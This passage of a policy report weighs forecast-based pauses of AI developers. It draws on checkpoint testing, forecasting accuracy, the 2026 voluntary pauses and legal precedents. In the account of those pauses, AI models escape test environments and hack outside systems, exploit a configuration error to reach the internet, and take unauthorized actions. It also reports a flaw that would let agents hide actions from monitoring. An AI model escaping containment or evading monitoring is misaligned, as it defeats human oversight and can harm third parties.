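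### Tests during training and evaluators inside the company

Once training is under way, the company can test checkpoints, which gives the regulator a direct measurement of the model. If B's checkpoint already completes most of a simulated attack with weeks of training left, a forecast that B will cross the threshold is fairly safe. A poor result is harder to interpret because the model may improve late in training. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which solved Cooling Tower, a cyber range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best models can do.

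The result also depends on how much computing power the tester uses. In its main set of cyber tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models fairly, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks results would probably keep improving beyond that. Testing an early checkpoint with a low token limit therefore gives the regulator only a lower bound on the model's ability.

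Evaluators who work inside the company can see plans, checkpoints and unreleased models together. METR's project at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the best example so far. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

An outsider with access to a company's private information can correct what the company says about itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic claimed in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from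 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So a company and its evaluator could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, even when the model was finished and the evaluator had good access.

Forecasters with access to a developer's internal evidence still have to rely on judgment. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest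 internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders also can't check most of METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, especially when the aim is to slow followers down. A regulator with its own evaluators could read the evidence, but it would have to keep much of it secret from other companies.

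An eleven-week project like METR's would also be too slow for the nearest followers. If one began at B on the first day of a pause, the project would end when B was only about six weeks from the threshold. Evaluators would need to be at B, C and D already, because they would learn little about one company's next run by studying another.

### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Almost all published forecasts are about the best model in the world, whichever company makes it. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people predicted, about a year ahead, the best scores at the end of 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior and had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

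| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

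These forecasts were good except on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous ability, where the miss was largest. Forecasters expected scores to rise by 27 points, and they rose by 47. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch thinks some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

Expert panels have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting competitions. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey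 closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had found similar errors on three older benchmarks. A reader commented on the report that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three. That weakens the result, but the forecast was still about five years too late.

Todd's comparison shows the same tendency. Most forecasters on the panel expected the best model to reach a 3-hour time horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. Todd had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was 94% by September 2026. Todd blames expecting progress to fall back to its slower pre-2024 pace and treating scores as if they rose in a straight line, two errors that a regulator could also make.

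Other forecasts have overestimated how fast AI would advance. One is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that predicted very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65% of the pace, something the scenario placed six months ahead would take about nine months.

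AISI's estimates of AI hacking ability are the most relevant record for a cyber threshold. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either trend. A regulator waiting for a fourfold increase would have expected to wait 16 months at the first rate and a little over 9 at the second. AISI says its curve is not a prediction and cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold. Its test suite also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models succeeded on nearly all of them, so the suite could no longer measure those models well.

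These errors suggest that the spread of 0.5 in the worked example is realistic, or slightly too narrow. With that spread, about one forecast in three would be off by more than a factor of 1.65. AISI's estimate changed by a factor of 1.7, AI 2027 was too fast by a factor of about 1.5, and anyone who assumed that Anthropic would keep its old pace was wrong by a factor of 1.9. The spread may need to be wider because a forecast about one follower also has to allow for that company's own plans and luck. If the spread were 0.7, B's chance of crossing within 6 months would fall from 79% to 72%, while C's would rise from 28% to 34% and D's from 8% to 16%, making it harder to tell B from C.

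### Forecasts about named developers

No published test appears to measure how well anyone can forecast when a particular follower will reach a dangerous capability. Epoch's survey comes closest, because it also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could check the forecast for it.

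The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are far too few to show whether the forecasters had any skill. The questions also concerned OpenAI, the industry leader, and the answers depended on its judgment of its own models. Some respondents expected the company to be reluctant to raise its ratings, so they were partly forecasting what it would admit.

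Prediction markets take bets on which company will lead public model rankings, and somebody could check how accurate those odds were. But the rankings measure general ability, and Kimi K3's results showed how far that can differ from hacking ability.

AI systems may soon give regulators many more forecasts to use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A regulator would have to ask harder, conditional questions, such as when developer B will cross the threshold if developer A stops work and withdraws its model. AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions like this. Experts who spoke to the blog expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

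A company's choices may also be harder to predict than technical trends. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at a well-known forecast from 2021 and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. A follower's next model depends partly on technical trends and partly on decisions such as whether to postpone a training run, merge with a rival or use its chips to serve customers. A six-week postponement like Anthropic's would add more than a third to a 4-month lag.

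A regulator could start building a record of its forecasts now, and would need to do so before any pause, while every developer is still free to train. If it forecast the eight followers in Epoch's index twice a year, the first year's forecasts would give it 16 results once the last forecast period had ended. That would be enough to expose very bad forecasts but probably not to tell good ones from mediocre ones, because a general change of pace would make many of them wrong together.

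## What happened when developers held back on their own in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to wait several times, though no law required it. Such decisions are harder to forecast than a company's technical progress. Each company stopped some of its own work while its rivals carried on, so these pauses closely resemble the case in which a regulator binds only developer A.

### What each company stopped

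In the longest case, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public from February to June. The company called the model too dangerous for the public in April, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding the model, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, a blog sharply critical of Anthropic.

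Anthropic delayed only the release. It let AISI test the model, and in May it released another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from the company's own AI.

OpenAI's first pause came after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume after a separate check. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

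On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. OpenAI therefore held back a planned run partly because of a threshold, although the finding concerned its own model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

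Anthropic had similar accidents. Four of its models reached real computer systems during hacking tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company suspended some pre-release cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. By 1 September it had resumed most of this work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One safeguard blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person (Fortune, 2026). Suspending evaluations may have been sensible, but a regulator would have been wary of it, because people rely on those tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

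On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, and before restarting, the company fixed the flaws they had found.

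During that pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI continued the Astra line after giving up that version.

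Anthropic is still holding off on pre-training its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted this, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei's essay of 30 November gave better alignment as a second reason.

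The same essay announced the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, with an exemption for alignment, security and safety research. During the wait, the company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. It loses about three days of progress if the model would have made research 20% faster, and 14 days if the model would have doubled the speed.

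The two companies stopped different parts of the work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August and September, for about 25 days in all, and its August post mentions no halt to pre-training. Anthropic has postponed pre-training, but it can continue reinforcement learning on the base models it already has. Most recent capability gains have come from post-training, so Anthropic's six-week postponement may slow it less in the near term than OpenAI's shorter pauses slowed OpenAI. The effect on Anthropic should come later, when it would have been refining the new base model.

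### What rivals released in the meantime

| Pause or delay | Dates | What rivals released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) and GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a few days after the restart |
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning and internal use | 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) |
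| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

Google gained the most ground while OpenAI held back. It announced Argon the day before OpenAI restarted training, and Carbon four weeks later. By Google's own figures, Carbon outperforms Astra. Google limited early access to both models, but neither its announcements nor the press coverage described a halt to training.

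Google released Carbon eight weeks after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Rivals had taken 8 to 15 weeks to match earlier OpenAI models when nobody was pausing, and Google must have been training Carbon well before 20 September, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's pauses let Google catch up. Google's releases show that a rival with a training run under way keeps going when the leader pauses, as the running example assumes about B.

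Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause and ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. In those three weeks, a rival or regulator that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused, and a company that had agreed to wait as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting after OpenAI had restarted.

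METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review examined whether OpenAI could contain its models, not whether it had stopped training them.

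Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic's delay. techtrenches.dev notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts, but argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The legal risk is a good reason to accept that a delay happened, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

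METR's review inside Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the delay would have begun. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare the old schedule with the new one. They could also check the 14-day wait, since his essay doesn't mention any log or inspection of it. The wait would need checking because the rule depends on separating research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and Anthropic currently decides which is which.

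OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity over time, despite the commercial sensitivity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A halt to pre-training might then appear as a flat stretch in the figures. A halt to reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's in 2026, probably wouldn't, because perplexity doesn't capture most of what that training adds.

### What the pauses cost

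OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and in November that the September pause had hurt its competitive position. It estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Neither figure can be converted into months of lead.

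The pauses were too short for public scores to show their effect on progress. The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 15 points a year, so 11 days of lost progress amounts to about half a point, six weeks to about 1.7 points and four months to 5 points. The confidence interval on Claude Fable 5's score alone is 11 points wide, so even a complete four-month halt might not be detectable.

Amodei's claim about Mythos may well be right, but it concerns Anthropic's commercial lead. Keeping Mythos off the market shortened the period when Anthropic would be the only seller of a model that capable, but its researchers still had the model. A training pause slows a company's technical progress, which matters more than its commercial lead to a regulator trying to keep dangerous models from appearing.

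Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the rise is poor evidence about the cost of the delay. The prospectus had disclosed a delay a month earlier, and index funds had to buy the shares because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close.

### Policies that make restraint depend on rivals

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026 (techtrenches.dev, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

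The new policy still provides for delay while Anthropic is ahead. Under an appendix, the company would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. In the running example, if A had this policy, it would wait at most 4 months, because B would catch up then. If a regulator also stopped B, the same clause would let A wait up to 8 months, because C would then be its nearest active rival.

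The other two companies' clauses concern safeguards and don't mention pauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the framework again. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

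Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it will host embedded evaluators on its own but wants every other measure to apply across the industry. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet it went ahead with the six-week delay even though no rival matched it, which is slightly more than its policy or prospectus suggested it would do.

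Altman's position is less conditional. He wrote in a statement of 14 September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. The word "American" leaves open what OpenAI would do under pressure from Chinese companies. He also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and said that OpenAI now prepares a written safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. To apply that rule, OpenAI has to forecast how each planned run will affect capabilities, as a regulator would.

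### Whether the restraint was real

The critics' simplest explanation is marketing. The blog techtrenches.dev lists Anthropic's 2026 warnings beside its launches and financing, and shows that each warning came close to a launch or a financing event. Anthropic warned about AI that builds itself three days after filing confidentially for its stock market listing, and published the essay announcing the six-week delay eleven days after the listing. The author admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic released at least eight models between February and November, so nearly anything it published would have fallen near a launch. The blog's better point is that the products Anthropic is selling this quarter arrived on schedule, while the delay affected a training run that no customer can see.

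Another explanation is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that suit it better than its competitors. The investor David Sacks has argued that this is why Anthropic asks for regulation, which he thinks would lock in the current leaders. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* replies that the company's concern about safety is older than its commercial success, and that this concern helps it recruit researchers because they believe it is sincere. That exchange took place in June, before the training pauses. Regulatory capture explains a request for a law better than it explains a pause, because a pause gives competitors time.

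Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders can't see.

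Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, and that its example influences other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race faster. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company doesn't need to be in first place to set an example. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

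The pauses were probably real. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, so OpenAI had a clear reason to stop, and Anthropic reported its delay in a document for which it is legally liable. But each company decided what to stop and when to restart, and both kept releasing models. Marketing and caution could both have played a part, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

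### Why these cases say little about a binding order

Nobody restricted a follower in any of these cases. Anthropic chose to delay a run when it had recently finished training three models it hadn't yet released. OpenAI stopped when it urgently needed its engineers for security work. A regulator's order would restrict B because of what A had built, possibly at the worst moment for B, so B could lose much more than these companies were willing to give up.

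A company that pauses voluntarily has no reason to evade its own pause, so the 2026 cases can't show how often a follower would rush to start a run, hide its progress or file a late schedule. They also don't show whether followers ordered to pause would be more or less restrained than volunteers. An order would bring resentment and lawsuits, but it would also carry penalties and bind other rivals. Kaplan and Altman both cite uncertainty about rivals as a reason restraint is hard.

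Most of the pauses were shorter than the lag between companies. The nearest rivals have usually been 8 to 15 weeks behind, so a leader that stops for 11 days or two weeks will still be ahead when it restarts. These short pauses don't show what happens when a pause outlasts the lead. The hold on Mythos did outlast it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated attack by mid-May, weeks before the hold ended, but Anthropic kept training throughout.

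The closest thing to a trigger was OpenAI's announcement on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. No rival is known to have stopped work because of it. Anthropic was restarting work it had paused over its own accidents, and Google went on to unveil Carbon. This supports Alaga and Schuett's low opinion of purely voluntary pausing, though it is a single case, and neither Google nor Anthropic had promised to stop.

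## Laws in other fields that restrict people on a forecast

No government has yet stopped an AI company because of what its next model might do, but governments restrict people based on forecasts in other fields. The US Endangered Species Act protects animals that are not yet in danger of extinction but probably will be. US merger law can block a purchase because the buyer would otherwise have become a competitor of the company it is buying. The EU's Digital Markets Act can impose duties on a technology company that is about to become entrenched. Legislators and judges in these fields have had to settle how far ahead the government may look, how sure it must be, and what it may restrict.

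### Polar bears and bearded seals

The Endangered Species Act classifies a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction now, and as threatened if it is "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future". Officials must classify species using only the best scientific and commercial data available.

In 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened. There were still 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears, but the sea ice where they hunt, travel and find mates was shrinking, and climate models projected that it would keep shrinking. Industry groups, hunters and the state of Alaska sued because they thought the listing went too far, while other plaintiffs argued that the bear was already endangered. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the listing in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013), rejecting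 all seven of the challengers' arguments.

The agency had looked 45 years ahead because the main climate models gave similar results until about the middle of the century, then diverged according to what they assumed about population, technology and policy. The judges asked whether the agency had justified this choice and explained it clearly, not whether it was the best one.

An AI regulator could set its horizon in the same way, by forecasting under several assumptions and looking only as far ahead as the forecasts roughly agree. In the running example, B's chance of crossing the threshold within 6 months is 79% if progress keeps its current pace and 99% if the pace doubles, so B is likely to cross either way. C's chance is 28% at the current pace and 79% at double the pace. The polar bear method would therefore make 6 months a reasonable horizon for B but too long for C.

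The challengers also claimed that the agency had adopted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition of "likely", a probability of 67% to 90%, and then ignored it. The court held that the word has its ordinary meaning and that the agency did not have to define it. Leaving the word undefined is convenient for a regulator, but it makes borderline cases hard to decide. If the pace of AI progress is equally likely to double or stay the same, C has a 54% chance of crossing within 6 months, which is likely in the ordinary sense but below the panel's 67% minimum.

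Two of the models behind the listing had obvious faults. One assumed that the number of bears in a given area of ice would stay constant, and the government scientists who built it conceded that this was "almost certainly not valid". The agency called the other an early prototype. The court accepted both because the agency had published its methods, admitted the faults, and used the models only to confirm the direction and rough size of a decline that other evidence already showed. An agency must explain a model's assumptions and defend it fully if someone challenges it. The judges said two earlier pollution cases were different because the Environmental Protection Agency had not explained why its models' faults didn't undermine its rules.

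In 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most marine species, listed a population of bearded seals as threatened because it forecast that they would lose their sea ice by 2095. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2016), that was almost 50 years beyond the horizon of any earlier listing. A district judge in Alaska threw the listing out as too speculative, partly because the agency couldn't say how many seals there were or at what point they would face extinction.

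In *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated the listing. The agency had checked climate models against observations of sea ice in each region, and found that six performed reliably in some seas but only one did in the western Bering Sea. It had also published its methods and their limits. The judges accepted that projections after 2050 were volatile, but the law requires only the best data available.

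This reasoning is less helpful to an AI regulator than it looks. As the Ninth Circuit pointed out, everyone in the seal case agreed the ice would melt and disagreed only about how much, how fast and with what effect. Even if the agency was wrong by 15 years, the seals would still lose their habitat. For a 6-month pause, the forecast has to get the timing right. A forecast that C will cross the threshold eventually is almost certainly right, but it gives no reason to stop C now.

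The agencies also benefited from a lenient test. A court overturns a listing only if it is arbitrary or capricious, so a challenger has to show that the agency reasoned badly, not just offer a different forecast. Thirteen of the 14 outside scientists who reviewed the polar bear proposal broadly supported it, and the challengers couldn't name a study that the agency had missed. An AI company could probably mount a stronger challenge, since it knows more about its next model than anyone else. The Supreme Court also decided in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. Judges would still give weight to a regulator's technical predictions, but they would decide what "likely" or "foreseeable" required.

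### How far ahead the agencies may look today

The current rule on the "foreseeable future" appears to be *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2024), which lets the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service look as far ahead as they can make reasonably reliable predictions about the threats to a species and its responses. In November 2025 the agencies proposed returning to the 2019 wording, which, according to the National Law Review, extends the foreseeable future only as far as they can reasonably determine that both the threats and the responses are likely. The Trump administration has finalised other changes to the species rules this year, but apparently not this one.

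The two wordings can give different answers. If scientists can reliably estimate that a species has a 40% chance of facing a new disease in 30 years, the agency could look 30 years ahead under the 2024 wording, because the estimate is reliable. Under the 2019 wording, it probably couldn't, because the disease isn't likely. The drafters of an AI law would face the same choice. Under wording like that of 2024, a regulator whose 12-month forecasts had proved accurate could look 12 months ahead, even at developers that would probably not reach the threshold in that time. The regulator would still need a probability cutoff to decide which of them to stop.

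The Endangered Species Act also restricts people less on a forecast than on a present danger. It is illegal to kill, capture or harass an endangered animal. For a threatened species, meaning one likely to become endangered, the government may choose whether to extend those bans, according to a Fish and Wildlife Service (2010) memorandum. The Service used to extend them by default. Species it has listed as threatened since 20 August 2026 get only the protections it writes for each of them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions*. Federal agencies must check that projects they fund or authorise won't jeopardise species in either category, according to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”*.

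The polar bear's listing as a threatened species, which relied on a 45-year forecast, brought only narrow restrictions. American hunters could no longer bring home trophies from Canada, but the Service's special rule for the bear did not restrict activities outside the bear's range, including the greenhouse gas emissions that were melting the ice. The people most responsible for the danger therefore faced no restrictions under the listing. An order to halt a training run would burden a developer far more, so a judge could reasonably want stronger proof.

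The listing process is also much too slow to copy. The polar bear listing took more than three years from petition to final rule, and the first scientific review alone took 22 months. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, complains in *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026) that six species had waited 14 to 19 years for the protections the government proposed on 30 November, although the law allows one year for a decision on a petition. A follower 4 months behind would cross the threshold long before such a process produced its first report.

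### Whether Meta would have built its own fitness app

US law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Most disputed mergers are between companies that already compete, but the government can also object that the buyer would have entered the market if it hadn't bought a company already there. Lawyers call this "actual potential competition" (Cernak 2023). This objection resembles the question about a fast follower, because the government has to show what a company would have done next.

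The leading recent case concerned Meta, which makes the Quest virtual reality headset. In October 2021, Meta agreed to buy Within, a small developer that made Supernatural, a subscription workout app for headsets. Supernatural had 82.4% of the revenue among apps of its kind, according to the government's expert. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court to block the purchase until the agency could hold its own hearing, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built a competing app.

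The FTC had a plausible case against Meta. The Northern District of California's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2023) records that Meta was spending several billion dollars a year on virtual reality, had bought at least nine app studios in three years, and had built several apps itself. Meta had also considered expanding Beat Saber, a rhythm game it owned.

The judge, Edward Davila, had to decide how sure the government must be. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind his court, had never addressed the question, so he used the Fifth Circuit's "reasonable probability" standard, as A&O Shearman's *FTC Loses Preliminary Injunction Bid In Challenge Of Technology Company's Acquisition* explains. In a 1981 banking case, the Fifth Circuit had reasoned that "probability" alone means a better than even chance, and that "reasonable" means something higher. Some courts have been stricter,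 such as the Fourth Circuit, which required "clear proof" in 1977.

Merger law has no fixed time limit for forecasts, but it doesn't accept distant ones. In *BOC International v. FTC* (1977), the Second Circuit overturned an FTC decision that relied on a company's eventual entry into a market, because the court required evidence that the company would probably have entered in the near future.

Judge Davila accepted the legal theory and the FTC's definition of the market but refused to block the deal. According to Baker Botts, he found that Meta had the money and the interest to enter on its own but lacked the ability to create workout content and run a production studio, so such entry was not reasonably probable. The National Law Review calls the missing element "available feasible means". The FTC did not appeal, and the companies closed the deal.

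An AI regulator could easily make the FTC's mistake. Chips, a large budget and a public ambition to reach the frontier show that a company wants to cross the threshold and can afford to try, but not that it has the reinforcement learning tasks, data and staff needed for the dangerous ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at writing attacks than its general scores suggested. Under Judge Davila's approach, the regulator would have to establish that a follower had each resource it needed.

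In the worked forecasts, B's 79% would meet the standard and C's 28% wouldn't. C's 54% is better than even, but perhaps not by enough. A 3-point error in B's starting score could reduce its chance to about 45%, so a good lawyer for B would focus on that error.

The case also took six months from the FTC's lawsuit to the ruling, as long as the whole pause in the running example. Delay matters less in merger cases because companies often wait for the ruling before closing the deal, as Meta and Within did. B would have no reason to wait unless the law stopped its run during the case. Anthropic's draft bill has this problem because it would require the government to get an order from a federal judge.

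A merger regulator can check its forecasts more easily than an AI regulator could. If the FTC had won, Meta might have gone on to build a fitness app, which would have shown that the forecast was right. An order that stops B's run prevents anyone from finding out whether B would have crossed the threshold. An AI regulator would therefore learn how accurate its forecasts are mainly from the developers it decided not to stop, which would be the ones it thought least likely to cross.

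### Companies about to become gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has a large turnover or market value and one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the past three years. But Article 3 covers a company that doesn't yet have an "entrenched and durable position" if it will foreseeably have one "in the near future". The Act doesn't define "foreseeably" or "near future".

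To designate such a company, the European Commission must carry out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months. It considers the company's size, its data, how hard it is for users to leave, and whether its service becomes more useful as more people join. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. EU law therefore already treats a company's plans as evidence about its future position, as an AI regulator would have to do with a planned training run.

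The legislators' reasoning is similar to the case for covering developers before they reach the threshold. Digital markets can tip, meaning that a platform with a modest advantage attracts more and more users until nobody can catch up. It is easier to act before that happens than to undo it afterward.

Article 17 limits what the Commission may do based on such a forecast. Of the roughly twenty duties that apply to an established gatekeeper, the Commission can impose only nine on an emerging one, and only those that are appropriate and necessary to prevent the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. For example, it could require the company to let customers install apps from other sources, take their data elsewhere, or buy the same product more cheaply on another site, but it couldn't apply the ban on ranking the company's own products above those of its competitors. An emerging gatekeeper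 may also still grow by fair means. An AI pause would be much harsher, because it would forbid the follower from reaching the forecast level even by fair means.

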